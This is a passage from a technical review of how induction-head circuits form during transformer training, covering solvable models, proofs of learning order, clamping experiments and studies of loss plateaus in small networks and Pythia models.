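These calculations show that small steps, a fixed task and an unchanging learning rule are enough to produce a long plateau and a fast drop, but they can't show that real networks change suddenly for the same reason. Models with two equal parts, three equal parts or Reddy's unequal parts all produce similar loss curves, and ten parts that grow steadily without affecting one another produce a somewhat similar one. Fitting one of these curves to a training run would therefore be weak evidence of which mechanism was at work.

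The assumptions are also restrictive. Gopalani and Hu note that theories explaining plateaus in transformer training as movement between saddles have had to assume attention matrices with a simple diagonal form and initial weights close to zero. Saxe and colleagues found that networks with a common nonlinear unit followed their formula for linear networks reasonably well on one task, but expected the fit to depend on the task.

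Nam and colleagues argue that researchers should begin with solvable models and add nonlinear units only when these models fail. Their best example is a model of a network learning many separate skills, some of which appear in the data more often than others. After being calibrated on the first skill, the model predicted when a real two-layer network would learn the others. Predicting new curves is a much harder test than fitting a known one. But the real network had no attention, and the model assumed that each skill was already available as a finished unit, whereas an induction circuit's skill has to be built from parts.

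The models' predictions differ more clearly for interventions than for loss curves. If the parts are equal, supplying any one of them shortens the wait by the same amount. In Reddy's model, supplying the classifier would remove the slow first step, but if the previous-token head were supplied instead, learning α would still have to wait for ξ. Muşat and colleagues used a simplified transformer that also needs only three parameters for the transition. They could observe or remove individual parameters directly, but testing the effect of each part in a normal network requires clamping it during training.

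## Proofs about how a two-layer transformer learns the circuit

Reddy chose the three parameters of the simplified model to make it behave like a larger network. Muşat and colleagues started from a two-layer transformer whose weights could all change, and arrived at nearly the same three parameters. Their equations show whether the parts of the circuit develop independently, but only for this network.

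### From thousands of weights to 19 numbers

Each input consists of *N* pairs of an item and a label, followed by one of the items again. The network has to output that item's label. Items and labels are random vectors of *D* numbers, drawn afresh for every sequence, so memorizing them is useless. In each pair, the item also gets a random position vector, and the label gets the same vector with its two halves swapped. The swap never changes, so the network can learn to use it to match items with their labels. The loss is the squared distance between the output and the correct label.

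The network has two attention layers with one head each, then a linear output layer. It is simpler than a normal transformer in three ways. A single matrix replaces the query and key matrices of each head. The heads have no value or output matrices, so they pass on what they attend to without transforming it. Each layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it, which keeps information separate. This leaves 28*D*² weights, or 28,672 when *D* is 32.

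Muşat and colleagues proved that just 19 numbers describe all of these weights throughout training: three for the first layer, twelve for the second and four for the output. The proof makes three assumptions:

- All weights start at zero.
- Each step follows the population loss, meaning the average over the whole data distribution and not over a random batch.
- The data are isotropic, which means that rotating all the items and labels together leaves their distribution unchanged, and likewise for the position vectors.

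By this symmetry, rotating all items and labels by a matrix *E* leaves the distribution unchanged, so the average gradient must stay the same. The rotation turns a block *G* of the gradient that links items to items into $EGE^\top$, so $G = EGE^\top$ for every possible *E*. Only multiples of the identity matrix satisfy this, because flipping the sign of one coordinate forces the off-diagonal entries to zero, and exchanging two coordinates forces the diagonal entries to be equal. Blocks that link positions to positions can also contain a multiple of the swap, and blocks that link items to positions must be zero. Weights of zero fit this pattern, and every gradient step preserves it.

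The items are interchangeable in the data, so gradient descent never makes the network treat one differently from another. The network can only learn relations such as "the same item" or "the item from the same pair".

### Three numbers reproduce the transition

In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers grew large:

- *c*, for copying, is how strongly the output layer reproduces the labels that the second layer attends to.
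- *m*, for matching, is how strongly the final item attends to positions whose first-layer record contains the same item.
- *p*, for previous-token attention, is how strongly each label attends to the item before it.

(The paper calls them γ, β and α, which correspond to Reddy's ξ, α and β₁.) These three were enough to produce the transition, which came slightly sooner when the other 16 were held at zero. Muşat and colleagues made this comparison with 16 pairs and *D* = 32, and repeated it with other values of *N* and *D*.

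These runs used random batches and Gaussian vectors, so they didn't need the proofs' stricter assumptions. They are only weak evidence that reorganization isn't necessary, because the task offers hardly any other solution for the network to reorganize. The labels are new each time, so without the circuit the network can do no better than guess an average of what it has seen.

### Copying first, then matching, then the previous token

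The theorem about order also assumes that only the three numbers can change, that they start at zero, and that training is gradient flow, with infinitely small steps. The item, label and position vectors all have length one and are at right angles to one another. The final item always comes from the last pair, but the network can't use this because the random position vectors don't indicate where a pair is in the sequence. The proof also stops each position from attending to itself, which isn't standard practice.

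A number counts as having emerged once it reaches 1/2. Muşat and colleagues proved that *c* emerges first, *m* second and *p* last, with emergence times

$$T_c = \Theta(N), \qquad T_m = \Theta(N^2), \qquad T_p = \Theta(N^2)$$

where Θ(*N*²) means that for large *N* the time stays between two fixed multiples of *N*². Doubling the number of pairs therefore doubles the first time and roughly quadruples the others. In networks restricted to the three numbers, the measured times agreed with this, although the researchers lowered the threshold for *m* and *p* to 0.1 to make the gap between them easier to see.

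The reasons for the order are easiest to see in the rates of change. While attention is still close to uniform and *N* is large, the paper's equations reduce to

$$\frac{dc}{dt} \approx \frac{1-c}{N}, \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} \approx \frac{c\,e^{p}}{2N^2}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} \approx m\,\frac{dm}{dt}$$

Copying can start on its own because an untrained second layer returns the average of everything in the context, and the correct label makes up 1/(2*N*) of that average. Outputting the average is therefore slightly better than outputting zero. This advantage shrinks as the context grows, so *c* takes time proportional to *N* to learn.

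Matching depends on copying, because attending to the right label changes the output only if *c* is above zero. It also requires some record of which item came before each label. As in Reddy's model, the untrained first layer provides a weak record because its attention is nearly uniform, and the correct label's own item makes up about 1/(2*N*) of that record. The second layer's attention is also nearly uniform, so raising one position's score shifts only about 1/(2*N*) of the attention. Multiplying these two factors makes the gradient for *m* proportional to 1/*N*².

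Previous-token attention comes last, again as in Reddy's model, because its rate contains *m*, which is zero at the start.

Matching can therefore begin before the previous-token head is finished, and in this network it begins before that head has started to develop. The parts still affect each other's learning. The third equation implies that *p* is approximately *m*²/2, so the strength of matching alone determines how far previous-token attention has developed. In turn, the factor $e^p$ makes matching grow faster as previous-token attention improves.

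This rules out the strict form of conjunctive completion for this network, because only copying would develop in much the same way without the other parts. The growth of the other parts is coupled, and they start growing in a fixed order.

That order depends on starting at exactly zero. With random initial weights, *m* would usually be a little above or below zero, and *p* would have a small gradient from the beginning.

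### When the loss falls

A value of 1/2 is a lenient threshold. The table shows approximate numerical solutions of the full equations for *N* = 16. Its middle columns give the correct label's attention to its own item in the first layer and the final item's attention to the correct label in the second layer.

| Event | Time | First-layer attention | Second-layer attention | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
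| *c* reaches 1/2 | 11 | 3% | 3% | 0.98 |
| *m* reaches 1/2 | 260 | 4% | 3% | 0.97 |
| *p* reaches 1/2 | 450 | 5% | 3% | 0.97 |
| *m* reaches 2 | 600 | 17% | 4% | 0.94 |
| The loss has halved | 620 | 60% | 18% | 0.50 |

By the paper's definition, the induction head has emerged at time 450, but it hardly affects the loss at that point. The loss has fallen by only about 3%, nearly all of it from guessing the average. The theorem therefore gives the time of the parts' early growth, not of the transition. The transition time is still of order *N*², about 2.5*N*² for large *N* according to the equations, and the drop in loss lasts only on the order of *N*. Longer contexts should therefore make the transition later, and sharper relative to the training before it.

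The order also depends on what researchers measure. Matching reaches 1/2 first, but previous-token attention appears first in the attention weights. It is already at 60% when the second layer puts only 18% of its attention on the correct label. Someone with only checkpoints and attention scores would conclude that the previous-token head formed first. The theorem is therefore compatible with what Hoogland and colleagues observed in a small language model, where the previous-token head seemed to form first.

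The equations also predict that parts of the circuit that depend on one another can contribute very unequally to the length of the plateau. If the model started with perfect previous-token attention, the loss would halve at a time of about 30 instead of 620, because the plateau would grow with *N* rather than *N*². Starting with copying already learned would save only about 16 of those 620 units of time.

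### Is the change a true phase transition?

In physics, a first-order phase transition is a discontinuous jump from one state to another, while a crossover is a smooth change, however fast. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Phase Transitions in Attention* that you can't tell the two apart from growth times such as *N* and *N*². They studied only the previous-token part of the circuit, in a one-layer network that had to output the previous token at each position.

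Their theory describes which attention pattern is most probable, given a set of training sequences and a prior over the weights, and how this changes as the set grows. It does not model the course of training. With softmax attention, the two candidates are a pattern close to uniform and one that attends to the preceding token. In their main example, the second became more probable at about 300 sequences, and the loss dropped discontinuously. With linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the network first attended to all positions equally and then shifted gradually to the preceding one. Networks trained with Adam also showed the predicted transition.

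This could explain why the last part would form quickly without help from the others, which conjunctive completion doesn't explain. But Lavie and colleagues trained their network directly on the previous token, whereas the previous-token head in an induction circuit gets its training signal through matching and copying, unless it is useful for something else. Their transition also happens as the amount of data increases, rather than over the steps of a single training run.

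### Proofs that train one part at a time

Earlier proofs avoided the interactions between parts. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) used sequences in which each trigger token is always followed by the same token within a sequence, but that token can differ between sequences. It proved that, in a simplified model, three gradient steps are enough to learn the circuit. The first step changes only the second layer's output matrix, the second step only that layer's matching weights, and the third step only the first layer's previous-token weights. Muşat and colleagues later derived the same order without imposing it.

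Bietti and colleagues also trained the network normally, but froze some matrices for the first 300 steps. The output matrix could learn while attention was random, but the attention matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had learned. The matching weights were easier to learn with the previous-token weights frozen than the reverse. Learning both together seemed to work better still, which the researchers thought might be due to feedback between the layers. The previous-token weights also improved much faster for the first 64 positions than for later ones, probably because attending to a trigger's first appearance is enough, and that usually comes early.

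In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) explained where the first layer's training signal comes from. They trained the transformer on Markov chains with new transition probabilities for every sequence. The gradient of the first layer's attention contains the mutual information between each pair of positions, which measures how much knowing one token reduces uncertainty about another. In a Markov chain, each token influences the next and this influence weakens with distance, so a token shares the most information with the one before it. The gradient is largest there, and the head learns to attend to the preceding token. The proof also covers other patterns of dependence in which each token depends directly on at most one earlier token.

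Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, extended the analysis to tokens that depend on several earlier ones. They found that a feed-forward layer between the two attention layers first learns which earlier tokens matter, then each first-layer head learns to attend to one of those tokens, and finally the second attention layer strengthens its matching. The first attention layer thus learns before the second, the opposite of the order in Muşat and colleagues' theorem. The results are compatible because the networks and tasks differ. In particular, the first-layer heads in Chen and colleagues' model ignore token identity and attend by relative position alone. Together, the results mean that no single order of learning holds for every two-layer transformer.

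*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 19-number proof by much the same group, criticizes Bietti, Nichani and their colleagues for training one component while freezing the others. A staged proof shows that each part receives a usable gradient once the earlier ones are in place, so gradient descent can find the circuit step by step. But the researchers choose the order of the stages, so the proof can't establish that ordinary training would follow it. Freezing also removes the feedback that makes *m* and *p* accelerate each other, so the proof can't predict how long the plateau lasts or how steep the drop is. Nor can it be used to argue for conjunctive completion, because it makes the parts develop separately.

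### A wider class of tasks

The 2025 proof covers one task and one small network. Musat and colleagues extended it to what they call block-list tasks, in which the model predicts a token from a list of short blocks of tokens. These tasks include completing a repeated pair, following a chain of several pairs ("A B", then "B C"), and matching several preceding tokens instead of one. The networks can have any number of attention layers and heads, and they are trained with the cross-entropy loss used for language models.

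The new proof relies on two symmetries. Relabeling the tokens, while keeping any fixed associations between them, leaves the task unchanged, and so does shifting a block to another place in the text. As before, the average gradient must have both symmetries. The weights can therefore stay within a small set of meaningful directions, such as "attend to the previous position" or "output the token that head 1 retrieved". Musat and colleagues call this set an invariant manifold. For a two-layer network with one head per layer, it has 28 dimensions: four for the first layer, 16 for the second and eight for the output.

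The theorem proves that the manifold is invariant, meaning that a network that starts on it never leaves. Ordinary networks start from random weights, almost certainly off the manifold, so the theorem alone doesn't apply to them. It doesn't prove that such networks move toward the manifold, but Musat and colleagues found in experiments that randomly initialized weights became more aligned with it during training. The proof also assumes token and position vectors at right angles, a merged query–key matrix, and fixed matrices for what each head carries over. The researchers only sketch how to relax this last assumption.

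In a two-layer network trained on repeated pairs, four of the 28 numbers grew appreciably. Three were the strengths of copying, matching and previous-token attention. The fourth stored fixed associations in the weights, like the one between "Barack" and "Obama". With only the three circuit numbers kept, the network was 75% accurate on pairs it could solve only from context, compared with 77% for the whole network. With any two of the three, it was at most 5% accurate.

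Stored associations can lengthen the plateau. Once the network predicts common pairs correctly from its weights, their loss is close to zero, and they no longer supply a gradient for the induction circuit. Let $f_r$ be the share of queries with rare tokens, which the network can't memorize, and $f_v$ the share of common queries whose partner in the current text differs from the usual one. Musat and colleagues proved that the circuit's gradient shrinks to approximately

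$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\,f_v$$

of its size without the stored associations. If both shares are 10%, the factor is 0.19, so the circuit gets about a fifth of the training signal. Repetition has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair appears *b* times in the context, the gradient is about *b* times as large, as long as most of the context consists of other pairs.

The first result resembles the persuasive version of reorganization, because an earlier solution removes the easy gains and delays the circuit. But the network doesn't have to undo that solution. The remaining queries still provide a gradient, so the circuit can grow alongside the stored associations. Both formulas are limits, and the first assumes a very large vocabulary and associations already learned thoroughly.

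### Three possible circuits in a three-layer network

A three-layer network with one head per layer can build the circuit in three ways, with the previous-token head and the matching head in layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues trained several thousand such networks to find out which circuit wins. They varied the starting strength of matching in the 1–2 circuit and in the 2–3 circuit between 0 and 0.6, and started all other strengths at zero. After training, they kept one circuit at a time and counted the one with the lowest loss as the winner.

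Only the 2–3 circuit tended to win just from a strong start in its own matching. The 1–3 circuit benefited from a strong start for matching in the 1–2 circuit, even though that matching isn't part of the 1–3 circuit. The 1–2 circuit seemed to need both its own matching and the 2–3 circuit's to start strong.

Shared parts can explain much of this. The 1–2 and 1–3 circuits both use layer 1 for previous-token attention, so when one grows, it trains a part that the other needs. The 2–3 circuit needs layer 2 for previous-token attention, while the 1–2 circuit needs it for matching, so these two interfere with each other. Musat and colleagues suggest that a strong start for the 2–3 circuit indirectly helps the 1–2 circuit by suppressing the 1–3 circuit. This account fits the boundaries between outcomes, since a tiny change in the starting values could switch the winner between the 2–3 circuit and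 either of the others, but the boundary between the 1–2 and 1–3 circuits was blurred.

Coupling can therefore extend beyond a single circuit, with a part of one circuit speeding up or slowing down the growth of another. But the experiment is far from a normal training run. After every step, the researchers reset everything except seven numbers, the strengths of the parts that the three circuits use. A network with random values in all its weights and several heads in each layer would have many more possible circuits and many more ways for them to interact.

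## Experiments that hold parts of the circuit fixed during training

In an ordinary network, the most direct way to test whether one part of the circuit affects the learning of another is to supply one part ready-made and train the rest. Singh and colleagues did this with a method they call clamping. At every training step, they overwrote chosen activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes an input) with the values a finished circuit would produce, while gradient descent trained the remaining weights as usual. The idea came from optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to control particular neurons.

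Clamping part of the circuit changes the training run itself, unlike removing a head from a finished network. If the loss falls sooner when the network has perfect matching from the start, then learning to match caused part of the delay.

### The network and its training data

The network had two attention layers with eight heads each, a residual stream of 64 dimensions and no MLPs. It was trained on the task with two labelled characters and a third to label. The researchers used one image each of 50 characters from Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters. With five labels, there were 98,000 possible sequences. The researchers held out a fifth of the label pairs for testing, which left 78,400 sequences for training.

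The tests on new characters and label pairs showed that the network had learned a general rule, though it could in principle have also memorized some of the answers. A training run covered a million sequences, or about 13 passes through the data. Each run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, so it was quick to repeat with different clamps.

The researchers focused most of the clamping experiments on the strongest induction head. A network with only that head active in its second layer still had a plateau and a transition.

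### What each clamp left to learn

Singh and colleagues' five steps are (1) attending to the preceding token, (2) writing the record, (3) reading from the right parts of the stream, (4) matching and (5) copying. The match operation consists of steps 1, 2 and 4, plus the part of step 3 that reads queries and keys. The copy operation consists of step 5, plus the part of step 3 that reads values.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
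|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a transition lasting about 200,000 sequences |
| Attention to the preceding token | Steps 2 to 5 | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token head | Steps 3 to 5 | A transition lasting about 75,000 sequences |
| The match operation | Copying | A smooth fall from the start |
| The copy operation | Matching | A small plateau, then a transition lasting about 50,000 sequences |
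| The previous-token head and the copy operation | Query–key matching | Close to a smooth fall |

The paper gives these durations in iterations, but they appear to be in sequences, because it also gives the length of a whole run as a million sequences. At 32 sequences per update, 200,000 sequences are about 6,250 updates.

**Attention to the preceding token.** Forcing one first-layer head to attend only to the preceding token hardly changed the loss curve, although researchers often use this attention to track the circuit's progress. The short sequences may explain why. The labels are at positions 2 and 4, where an untrained head with evenly spread attention already gives the preceding character a half and a quarter of its attention. The network therefore starts with fairly strong information about that character, but still has to learn to put it in a form the second layer can use. By contrast,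 in Muşat and colleagues' equations with 16 pairs, where the untrained share was about 3%, perfect previous-token attention removed most of the plateau.

Clamping a different first-layer head, or several of them, also made little difference, but clamping all eight slowed learning severely. The researchers suspected that some of these heads normally help with copying. Removing heads from the trained network supports this. When they removed the five first-layer heads that were not previous-token heads, accuracy fell to 34% if they kept the second layer's attention as it was, but stayed at 99% if they kept its values instead. When they removed the three previous-token heads, accuracy was 99.9% with the attention kept and 70% with the values kept. The previous-token heads therefore mainly guide the induction head's attention, while the other five mainly affect what it copies.

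Clamping the whole previous-token head is more complicated, because a real previous-token head adds information about the preceding token to a residual stream that already holds the current token. Singh and colleagues kept the two apart by running the second layer twice. They first gave it the preceding token at each position and saved the attention weights. They then gave it the original tokens and applied the saved weights.

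| Position | Token | Input for attention | Input for values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Character A | A | A |
| 2 | Label 0 | A | 0 |
| 3 | Character B | 0 | B |
| 4 | Label 1 | B | 1 |
| 5 | Character A | A | A |

The first position keeps its own token because nothing comes before it, and the last keeps its own because it supplies the query. A transition still occurred, but it was much shorter. The researchers note that the clamp makes the task somewhat easier, since the network no longer has to separate two tokens in one stream. The persistence of a transition in this easier task strengthens the case that the induction head itself contains parts that depend on each other. However, the clamp also cuts off the first-layer heads that help with copying, which may have made the remaining transition longer.

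With the match operation held fixed, the induction head put all its attention on the correct label from the first training step. The network only had to learn to turn five label vectors into five predictions, and the loss fell along a smooth exponential curve.

To give the network the copy operation, the researchers used the induction head's attention scores for the two labels in the context as the logits of those labels, and ruled out the other three labels. This also lets the network start at a loss of about 0.69, the loss for guessing between two labels, which it would normally have to reach by training. It also skips the softmax that turns the scores into attention, and in Reddy's equations nested softmaxes account for part of the steepness of the drop in loss. The difference between 50,000 and 75,000 sequences is therefore a poor guide to which part matters more.

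Fixing both the previous-token head and the copy operation left the model to learn only how to match queries to keys. The paper describes the result as "a more exponential loss profile", a weaker claim than it makes about fixing the copy operation alone.

### Three subcircuits instead of two heads

The transition does not come only from the interaction between a previous-token head and an induction head, because the loss still did not fall smoothly when the network had a perfect previous-token head. It should have if only one part was left to learn, so the induction head must itself contain at least two interacting parts. One of them is copying, which the network learned smoothly once it had perfect matching. Matching also has at least two parts, because a transition remained when the network had perfect copying and largely disappeared when it had a previous-token head as well.

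Singh and colleagues therefore describe three subcircuits: the previous-token head, query–key matching and copying. These correspond closely to the three parameters in Reddy's model and in Muşat and colleagues' network.

Copying is the new element here, because researchers had often assumed it was easy and concentrated on how the head finds the right position. *Birth of a Transformer* had already given a reason to doubt that copying was easy, since the attention matrices in its experiments learned nothing until the output matrix had learned to copy.

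The evidence for more than two interacting parts is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. Singh and colleagues never trained the previous-token head alone, with both matching and copying supplied, so it could contain interacting parts of its own. Query–key matching could too, because its curve was only close to exponential.

The experiments with copying alone and matching alone, which together cover all five steps, provide the best evidence against conjunctive completion. Each operation took substantially less training alone than the whole circuit did. If the network learned the two independently, the whole circuit would take only as long as the slower one, so they must delay each other when the network learns them together, as coupled growth predicts. The copy clamp weakens this argument somewhat, because it makes matching easier than it would be in a normal network.

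Clamping is a weaker test of reorganization because forcing a head into its final role also stops it from doing whatever it did in the older solution. A faster transition could then mean either that clamping supplied a missing part or that it removed interference from the older solution.

### What if the match is only partly right?

In normal training, a head matches weakly before it matches well. To imitate this, Singh and colleagues fixed one second-layer head's attention at various intermediate strengths and left the other heads free to learn. They defined the strength *s* as the attention on the correct label minus the attention on the wrong one. At *s* = 0.4, for example, the head put 70% of its attention on the correct label and 30% on the wrong one.

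A simple calculation shows what coupled growth predicts. Suppose the head raises each label's logit by *c* times the attention on that label. The correct label's lead over the wrong one is then

$$c\left(\frac{1+s}{2} - \frac{1-s}{2}\right) = cs$$

The gradient with respect to copying, *c*, is therefore proportional to the strength of matching, *s*. Weak matching should slow the learning of copying, and at *s* = 0 the head should learn nothing that helps it choose between the two labels.

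The results fit this prediction. The loss fell exponentially when *s* was at full strength and more slowly as the researchers reduced it. When *s* was zero, the usual plateau and transition returned, because the network had to learn the task with its other heads. This experiment tests coupling more directly than the other clamps, which supply a part either perfectly or not at all. But the loss depends on the product *cs*, so reducing *s* would slow its fall even if *c* grew at its normal rate. A separate measurement of copying is needed to tell whether *c* itself grew more slowly.

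At *s* = −1, when the head attended only to the wrong label, the loss again fell exponentially. The network copied both labels from the context and then subtracted the wrong one. The researchers suggest that such "anti-induction" heads don't form naturally with more than two possible labels because imperfect versions work less reliably across different label pairs.

### More characters delay matching, more labels delay copying

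Increasing either the number of characters or the number of labels delayed the transition. The loss curve alone doesn't show why, so Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment, supplying two of the three subcircuits so that the model had to learn only matching or copying.

Increasing the number of characters slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while increasing the number of labels greatly slowed the learning of copying but not matching. With only the previous-token head supplied, both changes affected how quickly the model learned, so treating the induction head as a single part would have hidden the difference.

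They suggest that the network needs more precise matching to tell more characters apart, and more precise copying to reproduce more labels. How often each label appears in training may also matter. Each sequence contains two labels, so a given label appears in 40% of sequences when there are five labels, but in only 13% when there are fifteen.

The main clamping results held for five different sets of initial weights. The number of labels had a less consistent effect, and in some runs the full network learned fifteen labels as quickly as ten.

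The delay can become extreme with far more characters. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, a network trained on a purely in-context task with 12,800 character classes had trouble leaving the plateau, but it learned quickly when it started with a trained second layer.

Singh and colleagues speculate that larger vocabularies could delay the formation of induction heads in language models by making copying harder. Their experiments are only weak evidence for this, because the labels they used were all equally common, unlike words. A larger vocabulary also changes how text splits into tokens and how often those tokens repeat.

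### Several heads do the same job

The network ended up with several induction heads, although it needed only one. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other had almost no effect. Several heads still did well when each was the only second-layer head kept, so the small effect of removing a head does not mean it was irrelevant. The strongest head reached 98% accuracy alone, as did the other seven together.

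The heads' contributions add up, which is why removing a single head is a misleading test of how much it contributes. Suppose the heads together give the correct label a logit lead of 9 over its only serious competitor. Its probability is then about 99.99%. If removing one head reduces the lead to 5, the probability is still 99.3%, even though that head supplied almost half the lead.

Removing previous-token heads one at a time also gave a misleading picture of the connections between the layers, because only one head seemed to matter. When the researchers instead kept only one of the three at a time, one could support three strong induction heads, another could support two and the third could support one. The best pair, with one head in each layer, reached 90% accuracy when the second layer kept its normal values.

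Extra heads also made training faster. Singh and colleagues trained networks with only one second-layer head active. Each of the eight heads eventually learned the task alone, but later than the full network did. The head that learned fastest alone also became the strongest in the full network. When it was trained with just one other head, the loss curve was close to the full network's.

The order in which heads learned alone did not match the order in which they appeared together. The second head to appear in the full network was the third slowest alone. It shared two previous-token heads with the strongest head, so it may have benefited from the strongest head having already helped to train them. If so, coupled growth occurs between duplicate heads as well as between the parts of one circuit.

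Another possibility is that later heads learn to correct the mistakes of earlier ones. The researchers found mixed evidence for this and left the question open. The strongest head alone failed on 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences, and the other heads also seemed to do worse on those sequences than on average. But the strongest head was relatively poor at copying two of the five labels, which two later heads copied almost perfectly.

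Redundancy is also common in language models. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured how much better GPT-2 small predicts a random sequence the second time it appears. Fixing the outputs of the model's five induction heads at their averages removed 60.8% of this improvement. Fixing a group of 30 heads that included those five removed 94.7%, while fixing comparable random groups removed a median of 1.9%. Wang identified the group from connections in the weights and attributes its larger effect to redundancy, but some of the other 25 heads could instead perform earlier steps of the circuit.

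Backup heads can be even harder to find, because some become important only after another head fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied how GPT-2 small chooses between two names at the end of a sentence. Removing the three main heads for this task reduced the correct name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. In Singh and colleagues' network, by contrast, the weaker heads contributed all along, but their contribution was hard to see because the strongest head did so well.

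### Fixing weights or fixing activations

A seemingly simpler way to supply part of the circuit is to copy its weights from a trained network and freeze them. Singh and colleagues tried this with the first layer. The second layer learned much faster when the copied layer came from a network that had started with the same initial weights as the network being trained than when it came from one that had started with different weights.

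Both kinds of first layer recorded the preceding token well, but in different directions in the residual stream. A second layer is probably better from the start at reading the directions used by a first layer that began from the same initial weights. The researchers therefore clamped activations instead. The comparison also shows that a previous-token head is useful only to the extent that the next layer can read its output.

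Freezing query and key weights doesn't necessarily fix the attention pattern, because queries and keys also depend on the residual stream. The rest of the network can learn to produce a stream that makes random weights useful. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained transformers whose query and key weights stayed at their random initial values, and induction heads still formed. The models recalled the right value from a list of up to 30 pairs with 97% accuracy, compared with 100% for normal transformers. When the researchers fixed the attention pattern at random, accuracy was 11%. In *Birth of a Transformer*, freezing the attention weights did keep attention close to uniform, because the embeddings and most of the value and output matrices were frozen too.

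Clamping activations avoids this problem, but researchers have to know what the correct activations are. In a sequence with two labelled characters, exactly one label is correct to attend to. In ordinary text, the current word may have appeared ten times before, followed by different words, or not at all, and most predictions don't depend on induction. Şahin and colleagues changed the loss instead, which let them suppress induction as a whole in a language model but not supply matching or copying separately.

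The compute needed for clamping is less of an obstacle. Singh and colleagues estimate that each clamped training step takes about three times as much compute as calculating a progress measure on a saved checkpoint, because it also needs a backward pass for the gradients. If isolated parts of the circuit learn as quickly in large models as they did in the small network, shorter training runs could offset the extra compute.

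## Experiments on the plateau before the change

Clamping can show which parts of the circuit delay one another, but not what the network does during the plateau or what keeps its loss flat. Gopalani and Hu studied these questions in small transformers, using tasks for which they knew in advance where the network should attend. Their main task needs only one layer and no induction circuit, so their results are about how transformers learn attention in general and apply only indirectly to induction heads.

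### Partial answers and repetition

In the moving-window-sum task, the network reads 16 random numbers from 1 to 16, then a separator, and has to output 16 numbers. The first output is a copy of the first input. Each later output is the sum of two neighbouring inputs modulo 17 (the remainder after division by 17). If the input starts with 5, 9, 12, the output should start with 5, 14, 4. To produce the 4, the network has to attend to the 9 and the 12.

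The network had a single attention head without a softmax, followed by an MLP. Each training step used 256 new sequences, so the network could not memorize the answers. It soon learned to copy the first number, but it got most of the others wrong until the loss suddenly fell.

Other tasks also had partial solutions. When the network had to add two numbers of up to four digits, it first learned only the leading digit of the sum, which is always 0 or 1. When it had to rearrange a sequence into a given order, it first produced the correct tokens but in the wrong order.

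During the plateau, the network also tended to repeat itself. Within about 50 steps, the share of outputs that equalled the next output rose to about 80%, compared with about 6% for random outputs. The vectors inside the network came to point in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, excluding the first output position. Gopalani and Hu call this representation collapse. It was absent before training, and it arose in the attention layer, since the vectors entering that layer stayed distinct.

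The repetition did not come from the training data, because the network still used only a few distinct tokens in a task where neighbouring outputs always differed. Repetition seems easy to learn, because the loss had no noticeable plateau when the correct answer was the first number repeated 16 times. Gopalani and Hu leave open why the collapse happens. One possibility is that unselective attention gives every position a similar mixture of inputs, so the later layers have little information to tell the positions apart.

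Language models go through a similar state. Gopalani and Hu had early checkpoints of four Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, generate eight tokens in response to each of 100 science questions. The average similarity between positions was 0.4 to 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers were a single repeated token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2 7B, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint, and about 0.43 at step 600. These checks don't show that the collapse delays induction heads, which appear in Pythia at around step 1,000.

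### Supplying the right attention

Gopalani and Hu measured the share of the head's attention that fell on the correct positions. It rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8, partly between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was hardly falling. Repetition and similarity decreased over the same period.

One experiment tested whether attention controlled the length of the plateau by multiplying the attention on the correct positions by a constant during training. Multiplying it by 10 shortened the plateau, and the similarity peaked at only about 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened both the plateau and the collapse. This is good evidence that attention matters, but multiplying an attention weight by 10 also multiplies its gradient by 10. The network may therefore have benefited from learning attention faster as well as from having better attention.

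Gopalani and Hu also copied parts of a trained network into a new one and froze them. The new network trained without a significant plateau when they copied the embeddings, queries and keys. The plateau remained when they copied the MLP, or the embeddings but not the attention weights.

The result for the MLP may be misleading because the new embeddings and attention may not write to the directions that the trained MLP reads from. Singh and colleagues had the same problem when they froze a trained layer. A fairer test would supply everything except the queries and keys.

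*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attention experiment on two other tasks. In one, each output bit indicated whether the sum of certain input bits was odd or even. When each output depended on 8 of 16 bits, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers raised the attention scores of the correct positions, the network learned the task in under 1,000 steps.

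The other task used cellular automata, rows of cells in which each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The plateau lasted longer for longer rows, and with 512 cells the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the correct attention scores were raised, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at every length. The number of possible rules usually had no effect on the plateau, so the main difficulty was finding the relevant cells. These attention patterns depend on position, and Baherwani and colleagues caution that those that depend on content, such as induction, may behave differently.

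### Patching attention in Pythia

Baherwani and colleagues also studied Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained from ten random starting points. In one test, a model read a string followed by the same string without its last token, and had to predict the missing token. All the models with 160 million or more parameters eventually succeeded, though at different times, and some of the smaller ones never did.

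For each successful run, the researchers compared the first checkpoint that gave the right answer with the one before it, usually 1,000 steps earlier. They ran the earlier model with the later model's attention patterns in up to 16 heads and left everything else unchanged. This recovered most of the difference in the probability of the right answer. The important heads included a previous-token head and a head that attended to the token to copy, and the model needed both.

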